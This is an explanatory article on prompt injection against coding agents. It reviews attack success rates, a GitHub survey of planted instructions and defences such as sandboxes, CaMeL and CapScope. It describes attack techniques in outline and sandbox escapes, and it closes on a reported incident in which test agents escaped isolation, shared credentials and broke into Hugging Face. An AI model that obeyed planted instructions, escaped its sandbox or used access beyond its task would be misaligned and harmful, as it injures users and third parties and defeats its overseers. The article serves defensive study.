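The researchers created two kinds of training examples. When the lower-ranking instruction was compatible with the higher-ranking one, the correct answer followed both. When the two conflicted, the correct answer was the one the model would have given without the lower-ranking instruction. For tool results, the researchers planted instructions in the text and trained the model to answer as though it had never seen them. The method made GPT-3.5 Turbo more resistant to attacks, including some types missing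 from its training, but the model also refused some harmless requests.

Considering where an instruction came from is better suited to prompt injection than refusal training is. In the login job, the malicious test outputs an instruction to replace a key. A model that considers only whether an action is harmful may well follow it, but one that considers the source has a reason to ignore it, since the instruction came from a test's output and the developer never asked for a new key.

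The ranking is still learned behaviour, and it can fail on text unlike anything in the model's training. Fu and colleagues note that defences that look effective against a fixed set of attacks may fail when attackers adapt their text to the defence. An attacker can keep trying new wordings with little effort, whereas rewording does not help against a parameterised query.

Coding also produces many cases with no conflict for the ranking to settle. In 0DIN's demonstration, the developer wanted the project running and the set-up notes explained how, so following the notes appeared to be obeying the user. Wallace and colleagues treated every instruction in a tool result as something to ignore. A coding agent trained to do that consistently would ignore installation guides and the advice in error messages, which would make it much less useful. Rule files are an even harder case, because the harness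 loads them so that the agent will follow them.

One tool result can also mix text from several people. Sentry's server returned the company's own advice together with text written by the report's sender. If the model gives the whole result one rank, it must trust either the sender too much or Sentry too little. To rank the two separately, it needs reliable labels within the result, and a developer can easily leave one out, as the Azure DevOps server shows.

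An attacker may not need to give the agent any instructions. Fu and colleagues mention agent data injection, an attack that disguises the attacker's content as trusted information, such as security metadata. If a false record describes a malicious package as approved, an agent may install the package while obeying its user. A rule about whose instructions to follow doesn't address whether the record is true.

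A single ranking of sources also can't express that a testing service has authority over its own failures but not over the developer's files. Fu and colleagues suggest that software should record who produced each piece of feedback and what that party may control, then check sensitive actions against this record before they run. They have not built or tested such a system, but it would move the decision to allow an action out of the model, so planted text could not change it by persuading the model.

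## How often do these attacks succeed?

Researchers measure prompt injection by its attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attacker reaches their goal. Published rates run from 0% to nearly 100%. Newer models resist planted instructions better than those of 2025, but much of the spread comes from differences between the tests. A rate depends on how many attempts the attacker gets, whether they can adapt to the defence, and which safeguards are on.

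### What the percentage counts

Suppose a team tests a coding agent on ten scenarios, each an ordinary job in a project that contains planted text, and attacks each scenario 15 times. Six of the 150 attempts succeed, a rate of 4% per attempt. The team could instead report the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded, which would be 10% if all six successes came in one scenario and 60% if they came in six different ones.

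The success rate over many attempts matters more to a company with one valuable secret, because an attacker only has to steal it once. The rate per attempt is more useful for estimating how many agents a single poisoned web page will compromise. If a percentage is given without the number of attempts, readers can't tell which rate it is.

Researchers also have to decide what counts as success. Some count any forbidden command the agent runs. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them, was stricter and required competitors in its Indirect Prompt Injection Arena to hijack an agent without its user noticing. Dziemian (2026) reports that 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts on 13 leading models, and that no model was immune. Each person made nearly 590 attempts on average and could spread them over many models and scenarios.

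An attack success rate also does not measure whether the agent still does its job. An agent that ignored everything it read would have the best possible rate, 0%, but would fix no bugs.

### AIShellJack

In 2025, Liu and colleagues built AIShellJack, one of the first large tests of coding agents. It contained 314 attacks covering 70 techniques from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of methods that real attackers use. They tested Cursor and GitHub Copilot on five real codebases. In each test, they loaded a poisoned rule file, gave the agent a normal programming job, and recorded the commands it ran.

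Success rates ranged from 41% to 84%. They were similar across programming languages, and the attacks worked with both Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as the underlying model. Removing the agent's direct terminal access did not fully solve the problem, because the agent could still write the harmful action into source code that the developer would later run.

These figures are out of date, since both models have had several successors. The test also favoured the attacker by putting the text in a rule file, which an agent is meant to obey. The same text in a stranger's bug report might have succeeded less often. Fu and colleagues' experiment showed how much an attack's success can depend on where the text appears.

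### Fixed and adaptive attacks

AIShellJack used a fixed collection of attacks, which makes it easy to compare products. But a real attacker whose first attempt fails can change the wording and try again. Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* describes an adaptive test, in which an automated system refines its attacks in response to what the model does. Google makes these attacks as strong as it can, on the grounds that weak ones reveal little about how susceptible a system is.

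SecurityWeek reported that when Google's researchers let attacks adapt to the defences they had added to Gemini 2.0, the success rate rose in 16 of 24 cases. Google then trained Gemini 2.5 on attacks that its automated system had found. The training clearly helped against one adaptive method, which generates many variations of an attack, discards those that fail and develops the promising ones. In a test involving email, the method's success rate fell from 99.8% against Gemini 2.0 to 53.6% against Gemini 2.5, according to SecurityWeek.

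*The Attacker Moves Second*, a 2025 paper by Milad Nasr and colleagues that Willison discussed on his blog, made the same point about published defences in general. The defences had low reported attack success rates, but adaptive attacks defeated them. A defender has to commit to a design first, and the attacker can then study it. A low success rate for attacks that existed before the defence is therefore weak evidence about attacks designed afterwards.

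Fixed tests also become less useful as models improve. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that OpenAI has retired two of its older prompt-injection tests because recent models score almost perfectly on them. Those scores partly reflect real progress, but the attacks in the tests stayed the same while the models improved.

### Results for newer models

In late 2025, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 did better than its rivals on a Gray Swan prompt injection benchmark. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* puts the success rate of attacks on the model at 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for a hundred, so the single-attempt rate alone understates the risk from repeated attacks. Rates for competitors such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 went as high as 92%.

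In Anthropic's February 2026 results for Claude Opus 4.6, the success rate of attacks depended on the kind of work the agent was doing. In a constrained coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded, even without additional safeguards. In a test where the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, VentureBeat reports that a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. After 200 attempts, safeguards lowered the success rate from 78.6% to 57.1%.

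The 0% is encouraging for coding agents, but a benchmark only measures the attacks it contains. The AI Now Institute's Friendly Fire attack, which used misleading documentation, later worked in Claude Code with Opus 4.8, a newer model. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result yet on an external Gray Swan benchmark for prompt injection. However, its scores on the company's coding and computer-use safety tests fell between those of Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, so it was not safer than both models on every measure.

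OpenAI published results from an outside test and an internal test of GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. The outside test used 1,810 attacks that Gray Swan selected from its competitions earlier in the year. They covered coding, computer use and other tool use, with goals such as stealing data, destroying it or making unauthorised payments. With 15 attempts per scenario, the estimated attack success rate was 8.5% for Astra with safeguards enabled and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. People had written these attacks by April, months before Astra's release, so the 8.5% is weak evidence of how often an attacker who had practised on Astra itself would succeed. It also isn't directly comparable with the Opus 4.5 figures, which come from a different collection of attacks.

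The internal test used GPT-Red, an automated attacker that OpenAI developed. The share of queries in which the model resisted an indirect injection rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, so failures fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, a factor of 18. On Gray Swan's attacks, the failure rate fell only by a factor of about three. Some of the gap is because the Gray Swan figures cover runs of 15 attempts rather than single queries, but converting them to single attempts (with the formula below) gives roughly 2.1% and 0.6%, still only a factor of 3.5.

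This is probably because OpenAI also trains its models against an automated attacker of this kind, so Astra may have become especially good at resisting that style of attack. The improvement on Gray Swan's attacks, which people outside OpenAI wrote, is smaller and probably a better guide to how well the training carries over to other attacks.

*FrontierBreach*, from the security firm PromptArmor, is a benchmark of long office jobs, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy. PromptArmor says it is the only known benchmark on which any attack has succeeded against Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. The firm has a commercial interest in finding attacks that others miss. But if the claim is right, a perfect score for Gemini 4 Carbon on another benchmark may only mean that the attacks in it were too weak.

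### From one attempt to a thousand

A rate of 0.21% sounds negligible, and for one attempt it nearly is. If an attack succeeds with probability *p*, it fails with probability 1 − *p*. If the attempts are independent, the probability that *k* of them all fail is (1 − *p*)^*k*, so the probability that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

The table applies this to OpenAI's two internal figures, treating each query as one attempt.

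| Attempts | Failure rate 3.77% | Failure rate 0.21% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.8% | 0.2% |
| 15 | 44% | 3% |
| 100 | 98% | 19% |
| 1,000 | Almost 100% | 88% |

With the improvement, an attacker needs about 330 attempts for an even chance of success, up from about 18. Someone who has to open a new bug report for each attempt will probably attract attention before then, but someone who can test attacks on their own copy of the agent can make thousands of attempts in private and then use one that worked.

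By the same formula, a model with a true attack success rate of 0.21% would resist 200 independent attempts in a row about 66% of the time. Recording no successful attacks in a test of that length is therefore weak evidence that the true rate is zero.

Real attempts aren't independent, though, and in the Opus 4.5 results this matters much more at a hundred attempts than at ten. Starting from a 4.7% success rate for one attempt, the formula predicts 38% for ten, close to the 33.6% Gray Swan measured. For a hundred attempts it predicts 99%, but Gray Swan measured 63%.

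This is probably because some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. Suppose an agent is completely safe in half of its scenarios and vulnerable in the other half, where each attempt succeeds 0.42% of the time. The average is still 0.21%. After 15 attempts per scenario, the attacker has succeeded in about 3% of all scenarios, as the formula predicts. After 1,000 attempts per scenario, the attacker has succeeded in nearly all the vulnerable scenarios and none of the safe ones, so the overall rate is about 49%, not the 88% the formula predicts. Applying the formula to the average overstates the result of many attempts whenever the chance of success varies between scenarios.

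Adaptation pushes in the other direction. An attacker who learns from each failure has a better chance on the next attempt, so *p* rises as the attack goes on. The exact expression replaces the single *p* with a separate probability for each attempt, given that all the earlier ones failed:

1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*ₖ)

Nobody can calculate this from an average rate alone, so the 88% is best read as an illustration of how quickly small risks add up. A determined attacker could do better or worse.

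The expected number of successes is *k* × *p*, whether or not the attempts are independent. If 10,000 agents read the same poisoned page and each has a 0.21% chance of obeying it, the attacker can expect about 21 successes. But *p* is hard to know for a particular page, since an unusually good attack may succeed much more often than the benchmark average.

### What people plant on GitHub

Laboratory rates describe what happens once an agent reads an attack, not how often it will read one. In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) investigated that frequency on GitHub, where anyone with an account can write text that a project's agents may read.

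The researchers analysed 142.7 million issues, pull requests and comments from August 2025 to September 2026. They first searched for suspicious phrases, but mostly found people discussing prompt injection. Of 123 candidates from one month, 116 were false alarms. So they searched instead for hidden text, which GitHub doesn't display to human readers but an agent receives in full.

About 4.9 million items contained hidden text, most of it harmless notes and markers left by software. Two language models narrowed these to 13,141 that seemed to address an AI. In 60% of those, the hidden text came entirely from the project's own template for new issues or pull requests, which GitHub copies into every submission. The researchers reviewed the remaining 5,251 by hand and confirmed 2,281, or about 16 per million items searched.

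| Use of the hidden text | Findings | Share | Typical example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects directing their own agents | 1,519 | 67% | An agent claims a task so that other agents leave it alone |
| Steering what an AI writes | 374 | 16% | A team asks its AI reviewer to comment in Japanese |
| Restricting or exposing agents | 345 | 15% | A project tells contributors' agents not to fill in a section meant for people |
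| Attacks | 43 | 2% | A false bug report asks a project's agent for its credentials |

Most of this text is therefore not an attack, and counting every hidden instruction as one would overstate the threat about fiftyfold. The rate of hidden instructions in newly opened issues and pull requests rose from 7.0 per million in June 2026 to 15.4 per million that September. Nearly all of that growth came from projects directing their own agents. Attacks showed no clear trend. There were 15 in June, 11 of them from one account on a single day, and four in September.

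Even a capable model had difficulty telling the attacks apart from the other items. The second of the two models labelled 1,019 items as attacks, but only 32 were. It put another 11 real attacks in the wrong category, and the researchers found those by hand. Many of the false alarms were a project's own instructions to its agents, which can be worded as forcefully as an attacker's.

Attackers could also try to forge legitimate hidden messages. In ten projects, Nakibly and Babo found 47 hidden markers that recorded an approval, a readiness to merge or a skipped check. Anyone who can comment can type the same marker. A forgery would work only if the receiving software did not check who wrote it, which the researchers did not test. They found no attack that copied a project's real marker.

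The 43 attacks amount to one in every 3.3 million items, but the attackers chose their targets. Nineteen attacks were in repositories belonging to Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub or Elastic. More than half addressed a specific agent that the project ran, usually one that sorts new issues. In nine cases the attacker named that agent's real tools or output fields, and so had evidently studied the project's set-up. Of the 43, 19 tried to steal secrets, 16 tried to get the agent to do some other job for the attacker, and eight tried to falsify its verdict on a submission.

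Some of the people who wrote these attacks may have been security researchers. Six attacks sent data to services that researchers often use to prove that an attack works, and the typical account was nearly three years old. Nakibly and Babo still counted these as attacks because such services can also receive real secrets.

The true number of attacks is higher than 43, because the search covered only hidden text in public material on one website. It would have missed the misleading set-up notes that 0DIN used, because they were not hidden, and the false error reports in agentjacking, because they go to Sentry. The researchers also had complete data on new issues and pull requests for only four months, and a much smaller sample of comments and earlier activity.

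To test whether the attacks would have worked, the researchers replayed all 43 offline against five models standing in for the targeted agents. One small, fast model carried out 19% of them. When the researchers first removed hidden comments from the text, no model carried out any of the attacks, though removing them would also delete the messages that projects send to their own agents.

The choice of model can matter greatly to a project that attracts attackers. The study found four attacks in the repository of Google's Gemini CLI between March and August 2026. If an agent there read all four and each had an independent 19% chance of working, the chance of at least one success would be about 57%. If each instead had the 0.21% chance that OpenAI measured for Astra on OpenAI's own test, the chance of at least one success would be less than 1%.

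## Which protections still hold once the model has been deceived?

Even a model that resists nearly every planted instruction will eventually obey one. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports an attack success rate against Claude Opus 4.7 on a Gray Swan benchmark of roughly 0.1% for one attempt and 5–6% after a hundred adaptive attempts. When an attack succeeds, the attacker's gain depends on the protections around the model. These protections differ in how much they enforce without relying on the model's judgement and in how much useful work they prevent.

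A security policy in the prompt can't enforce itself, so it works only while the model keeps following it. *SKILLSHIELD* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) added such policies to coding agents and tested them with harmful requests to run code. Across six models, the average success rate of these requests fell from 67.4% to 43.6%. The agents refused only 0.14% of ordinary tasks on safety grounds.

### Approval prompts

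An approval prompt still stops the agent, because the harness waits for an answer even if the model has been deceived. The protection then depends on how carefully the user reads the request. Anthropic earlier reported that Claude Code users approved about 93% of prompts. That rate doesn't prove carelessness, since most requests are presumably harmless. But the company also says people pay less attention to each prompt as the number grows, and someone who has just approved fifty test runs is unlikely to read the next request closely.

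Anthropic also found that experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, and interrupt the agent more often while it works. This style of oversight is a sensible way to catch an agent that is slowly going off track, but it does little against a theft that takes a single tool call.

Prompts help even less when the attacker has fooled the person too. In a February 2026 exercise, an Anthropic researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code what looked like routine set-up instructions. They included a request to send cloud credentials to an outside address, and Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. Training a model to distrust outside text doesn't prevent this, because the request came from the user. Anthropic concluded that only limits on file and network access would have stopped the attack.

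Software can at least ensure that an approval covers one exact action. In *SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026), a component outside the model compares each action with the request that a policy, and sometimes a person, has approved. If the recipient of an email changes after approval, the component blocks the email. The system also gives the model short summaries instead of raw private data. Ma and Schmid tested it on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking and travel tasks with planted instructions. The attack success rate fell from 31.5% to 0.6%, and the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 70.1% to 60.8%.

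### File and network limits

Claude Code's sandbox lets the agent read files but write only inside the project folder, and gives it no network access by default. The operating system enforces these limits. A deceived agent might still read a stored password but would have no direct way to send it out.

The sandbox also interrupts the user less, because the harness can skip approval for actions that stay inside it. In Anthropic's internal use, it cut the number of approval prompts by 84%. The drawback is that some jobs need access the sandbox blocks. Even if the login tests can run without the network, for example, installing a missing package usually requires it. Anthropic calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance" because somebody has to configure each new capability.

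Claude Cowork has a stricter boundary, since most of its users are not programmers and can't be expected to judge shell commands. It runs code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system, which can access only the folders the user has shared. The user can make a folder read-only, or let the agent change files but not delete them. A deceived agent can still damage any file it is allowed to change.

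The isolation caused two practical problems. At first the whole agent ran inside the virtual machine, so Cowork stopped working whenever the machine failed to start. Anthropic fixed this by moving the agent's loop outside and leaving only code execution inside. But a company's security software still can't monitor activity inside the virtual machine. Administrators can export logs afterwards, but Anthropic acknowledges that this is not the same as live monitoring.

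A list of approved network addresses is also a less precise limit than it appears. After PromptArmor moved files out of Cowork through Anthropic's own API, Anthropic concluded that approving an address gives the agent access to every function available there. It added a proxy, a program that inspects outgoing requests and lets them through to the API only if they carry the session's own access token. The agent can still use the API, but not with someone else's account.

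### Credentials

An agent can't leak a credential that never enters its sandbox. Cowork keeps the user's credentials outside the virtual machine and gives the machine a token with fewer permissions, valid for one session. Anthropic can revoke that token without affecting the user's own login.

A deceived agent can still do anything its token permits. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential does not establish which actions are authorised. In the attack on GitHub's MCP server, if the token had covered only the public repository, reads of private repositories would have failed even with the model fully deceived.

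The developer then has to predict what the job will need. If the login bug turns out to involve a second repository, the agent must stop until someone issues another token. A short token lifetime is less disruptive, but it protects mainly against later use. A thief can't use a token the next day if it expires after an hour, but an agent can copy a repository in minutes.

None of these limits would reliably stop the agent from replacing the key in the login project.

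### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) adapts Willison's lethal trifecta into a design rule. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

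Editing a file counts as changing state, so the rule covers the login key as well as data theft. An agent that needs all three properties should run only under supervision, such as a person approving its actions.

One of Meta's examples is an internal coding agent that needs to access and change production systems, so Meta restricts its exposure to untrusted input by checking who wrote each piece of data before the agent reads it. People can restore material that the filter wrongly excludes. This could work in a company whose employees write most of what the agent reads, but it would be hard to apply to a project that depends on hundreds of outside packages.

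The login job has all three properties, because the agent reads a stranger's test, has access to private source code and edits files. Read strictly, the rule requires supervision for nearly every repair of this kind, so the developer has to answer prompts again. An agent can sometimes avoid the need for supervision by changing its permissions during a session. In Meta's example, the agent first researches a problem on the internet, then permanently loses the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. A repair can rarely be split into stages like this, since the agent has to edit the code after reading it.

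Meta doesn't present the rule as complete protection. An agent with only two of the properties can still make mistakes or repeat false information, and a user may approve a warning without reading it.

### CaMeL

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, lets an agent use untrusted data without letting that data choose the agent's actions. It builds on Willison's 2023 proposal to divide the work between two models. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe the design:

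1. A planning model receives the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. It has seen no untrusted data.
2. An interpreter, the software that executes the program, makes the tool calls. It stores the results in variables whose contents the planner never sees.
3. If the program needs a fact from an untrusted document, the interpreter gives the document to a second model. This reading model has no tools and can only return a value, such as an email address.
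4. The interpreter records where each value came from and who may read it. A value derived from untrusted data is also untrusted.
5. Before each tool call, a policy checks the arguments and their records, then allows or refuses the call.

*CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) describes a user who asks an assistant to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder. Planted text in the email can't make the assistant forward the whole inbox, because the program contains no such step. It might still make the reading model return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. Willison's original design would have sent the reminder to that address. CaMeL records that the address came from an email, so a policy that accepts only trusted recipients can block the message or require the user's approval.

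According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo in the original tests while completing a comparable share of tasks. Later tests also found strong security, but at a much higher cost.

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, tested CaMeL with five models on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo. They set no data policies, so the test measured the effect of separating planning from reading. The average attack success rate fell from 12.9% to 0.2%, with most of the drop coming from older models. GPT-4.1's rate fell from 36.1% to 0.5%. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, though attacks designed for it might have done better.

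The same researchers also tested CaMeL on AssetOpsBench, a benchmark of professional tasks with several steps. CaMeL lowered the task completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Part of the difficulty is that the planner must write code to handle a tool's output before seeing any, so the researchers had to describe each tool's output format to get reasonable results.

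Every attack that still succeeded crossed from one agent to another. The first agent put an untrusted value into its instructions for the second, and the second agent's planner treated that value as part of a trusted request. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by passing instructions and data separately. After this change, no attack in their benchmark succeeded, but scores on AssetOpsBench fell by a further 3.2 points on average.

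Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, three times each. With its data policies on, CaMeL blocked every attack in the runs that finished, but it completed only 18 of 48 ordinary runs, about half as many as with the policies off.

The policies are useful because separation can't stop every attack. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the user's task didn't call for the tool the attacker needed, so a plan made in advance would normally leave it out. In the other 47, the legitimate plan could contain everything the attack required. If the user asks the agent to make a payment described in a file, for example, an attacker only has to change the file. A policy that refuses to send money on the basis of untrusted data blocks the forged payment, but also the real one.

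Garby and colleagues built an alternative in which a program can explicitly accept an untrusted value for a particular use. It completed roughly twice as many banking tasks as CaMeL with policies, and attacks succeeded in only two of the 1,296 runs that were attacked. Both involved a file that told the agent whom to pay. The agent had to accept untrusted information from the file to complete the task, which also let the attack through. I see no way to tell a legitimate value from a malicious one by its recorded origin in this situation.

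Nikolaou and colleagues address a smaller problem with CaMeL, which checks its policies at each tool call, so a long job may fail at the last step. Their extension checks some rules against the whole program before it runs and prompts the planner to repair any violation.

### CapScope

Bouras and colleagues note that CaMeL's developers evaluated it on web and email agents, not coding agents. A programmer can rarely plan a repair fully before reading the code. Bouras and colleagues therefore designed their harness, CapScope, to let the model read untrusted text and change its plans, but to limit what each agent can do.

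Before any agent opens a file, a separate model call receives the developer's request and the names of the project's files and folders, then proposes the permissions the whole job will need. Ordinary code checks the proposed permissions and sets them as the maximum for the session. The harness stores them outside the model's context, so text in that context cannot grant new ones.

Each permission is a pair Cap[*e*, *φ*], where *e* is a type of action (read, write or execute) and *φ* is a test of the arguments. A permission covers a proposed tool call (*t*, **a**) if tool *t* performs an action of type *e* and *φ*(**a**) is true. For example, a write permission might accept any path inside the source folder. The harness runs a call only if the calling agent holds a permission that covers it.

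An agent that delegates work to another can pass on a narrower permission but never one that exceeds the ceiling. A permission with test *φ*′ is no broader than one of the same type with test *φ* if every argument that passes *φ*′ also passes *φ*. The agent that runs the tests can therefore work without write permission, even though the agent that makes the repair needs it.

Bouras and colleagues tested this on five small Python repairs. They planted instructions to do plausible project work that the repair didn't need, such as running a local script. The instructions appeared in five places, including rule files, source comments and test output. The researchers ran each combination of repair and place three times under each of four sets of permissions, for 300 runs.

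| Permissions | Attack took effect | Repairs completed | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added restrictions | 47 of 75 | 72 of 75 | 145 s |
| One fixed list of banned actions | 46 of 75 | 70 of 75 | 140 s |
| One policy written for the task | 33 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 194 s |
| CapScope, with separate permissions for each agent | 3 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 316 s |

The list of familiar dangers made almost no difference, because the attacks used ordinary project operations. A policy written for the task helped more, but it still gave every agent all the permissions that any of them needed. CapScope completed as many repairs as that policy and let through far fewer attacks. The model was still often deceived. It proposed the planted action in 34 of the 75 CapScope runs, and the harness allowed it in three.

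CapScope failed to complete seven repairs. In two, the initial permissions left out a file that the agent had to edit. In another two, the agent running the tests found the correct repair, but the repair never reached the agent allowed to make it. The other three had passing tests but ran out of time. Blocking actions also slowed the agents down, since a deceived model often retried them.

The experiment was small and used one inexpensive model, Qwen3.5-Flash, so the success rates may not carry over to large projects. A long migration would probably need broader permissions and more exceptions. CapScope can ask the user to approve a missing permission, but the test ran with this feature off.

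### One planted instruction in both designs

Suppose the malicious test in the login project prints its instruction to replace the key. Nobody has published an evaluation of CaMeL on this task, but we can infer from CaMeL's design what should happen.

CaMeL's planner writes a program that runs the tests, gets a correction from the reading model and writes the result to a file. The test output, which contains the attacker's instruction, goes into a variable that the planner never reads. The reading model does read it and may follow the instruction, but it can only return text. If the program names the login file as the one to change, the key file is safe. If the program lets the reading model choose the file, the attacker's edit could reach the write step. A policy against putting untrusted data into source files would stop the edit there, but it would also block a legitimate correction, because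 that correction would be based on the same untrusted test output.

In CapScope, the agent that runs the tests reads the instruction directly, is deceived by it, and proposes to edit the key file. The harness blocks the edit because that agent has no write permission, whether or not the message is genuine. The legitimate repair can continue because another agent has permission to edit source files.

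The attack can still continue through other agents. The deceived agent may report the supposed key change to the coordinating agent, which may ask the repairing agent to make it. The edit will succeed if the repairing agent can write anywhere in the source folder, but the harness will block it again if that agent can write only to the login file. Bouras and colleagues attribute their three successful attacks to overly broad permissions, or to planted text that influenced which permissions an agent received. All three started in a rule file, which the coordinating agent normally reads.

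### When the check and the shell disagree

CapScope and most commercial coding agents check a command before passing it to a shell, which may interpret the command differently. *ParseGap* (Li, 2026) compared the permission checks in eight coding agents with what the shell actually did. All eight approved some commands whose effects violated the test policy. With two current models operating the agents, Li produced forbidden effects in all 16 combinations of agent and model. In 14 of these, the agent was running under rules configured to restrict it.

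Li disclosed the new flaws to the developers on 22 November 2026. They add to a known problem. Li counted 58 public security advisories about bypassed command approval in ten mainstream coding agents between July 2025 and October 2026. Li did not test CapScope, but its guarantee also depends on it interpreting commands correctly.

Li's proposed remedy, ShellPlan, reads a command once, turns it into a precise plan and runs that plan without a shell. In a test with ten models, none of 90 attacks succeeded, compared with 62 of 90 without protection. With ShellPlan, the models completed 74 of 100 ordinary tasks, down from 93. Smaller models accounted for most of the drop, and the six frontier models completed all 36 of their standard development tasks. ShellPlan accepts only a limited set of commands, so an agent sometimes has to rewrite a command or ask for approval.

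An approved command can still do harm even when it is interpreted correctly, and CapScope doesn't inspect the project code that a test run executes. Bouras and colleagues therefore recommend using CapScope with a sandbox.

### When trusted software reads the agent's files

A sandbox controls the processes inside it, but a developer's machine also runs software outside it. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, July 2026) describes seven ways around the boundaries in Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Antigravity. In almost every case, the agent wrote something it was allowed to write, and a trusted program outside the sandbox later acted on it with the user's full permissions, so the agent didn't have to break the sandbox.

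Rules that treat the project folder as a safe place to write offer weaker protection because editors and other tools act on settings in that folder without checking whether an agent changed them, as in the IDEsaster flaws.

The vendors fixed five of the seven problems. Google accepted the two in Antigravity as valid but lowered their severity ratings because it considered them hard to exploit. The researchers work for Pillar Security, which sells software to monitor such activity, but the fixes and published advisories support their main finding.

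Cohen and colleagues recommend that outside programs follow the same restrictions as the agent when they act on its files. They also want developers to approve any change an agent makes to settings that can start a program. These approvals would bring back some of the prompts that sandboxes removed, but far fewer than if the agent asked about every command.

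## Can an agent cause a breach that nobody asked for?

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No outsider had deceived the agents, and nobody at OpenAI had asked them to attack Hugging Face. They broke in while looking for a way to pass a benchmark that OpenAI had given them.

### The benchmark

The agents were working on ExploitGym, which tests whether an agent can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) describes 898 tasks based on real flaws in ordinary programs, Chrome's V8 engine, and the Linux kernel. Each task gives the agent a flawed program, an input that triggers the flaw, and a target machine to attack. The agent must use the flaw to run code with privileges it should not have, and prove it by retrieving a secret string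 called a flag. In the published version of the test, a second model checks that the agent used the intended flaw. With two hours per task, Claude Mythos Preview solved 157 tasks and GPT-5.5 solved 120.

In such a task, the agent has permission to break the security of only one target, and the same action against any other machine is an intrusion. General caution about breaking into systems would make the agent fail the test, so it has to keep track of which system it may attack.

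OpenAI wanted to measure its models' maximum capabilities. In its first statement on the incident, OpenAI (2026) said it had reduced the models' cyber refusals and turned off the production classifiers that block high-risk cyber activity. It relied on isolation to keep the test safe. The agents had no direct internet access and could connect only to an internal service that supplied software packages.

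### From the test environment to Hugging Face

OpenAI had several warnings. According to its technical report, agents in training runs had been using the package service since May to leave notes for one another, although OpenAI had intended them to work separately. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged unusual network activity. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run, but the staff on call advised that the run didn't need to stop. On 4 July heavy agent activity brought the package service down, and responders found that someone had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the service, blocked the flaw it had found, and resumed cyber tests on 7 July. The leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand why the agents' messages mattered.

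On 8 July, agents used another flaw in the service to reach the public internet. Two days later, one of them found 14 working Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset and shared them with the others. Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran code on 41 of the production workers that process datasets for Hugging Face. They also gained administrator-level access to a cluster of machines, collected more credentials and downloaded four private code repositories.

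The only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that appeared connected to ExploitGym or a related benchmark, according to a passage quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). OpenAI also found that the agents had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services.

OpenAI invited researchers from Redwood Research and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, to study the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counted about 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved were copies of an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol.

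### Detection and response

Hugging Face detected the attack first, and its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits a system in which language models sort through security alerts and look for connections. The company closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials and reported the intrusion to law enforcement. It reconstructed the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events, using an open-weight model after safeguards on hosted models blocked the work. It found no evidence that the agents had tampered with public models or datasets. When it published these findings on 16 July, it did not know whose model was responsible.

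The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected its data. OpenAI discovered its own role only after an alert on 19 July about agents attacking its infrastructure. On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and Hugging Face recognised two it had already replaced because of the attack. Hugging Face had contacted the FBI by the time OpenAI realised its models were responsible, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. OpenAI announced the connection on 21 July.

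OpenAI then blocked ExploitGym from running and shut down the research model. It also paused some of its frontier training for two weeks while it strengthened isolation and monitoring.

Schneier asks why the US government isn't charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and compares the breach to the Morris worm, an experimental program that spread out of control across the early internet in 1988. The comparison is imperfect because Robert Morris released his program deliberately, while OpenAI believed its agents were confined. But OpenAI had found one of its own services compromised less than a week before the attack on Hugging Face began.

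### Why the agents went beyond the task

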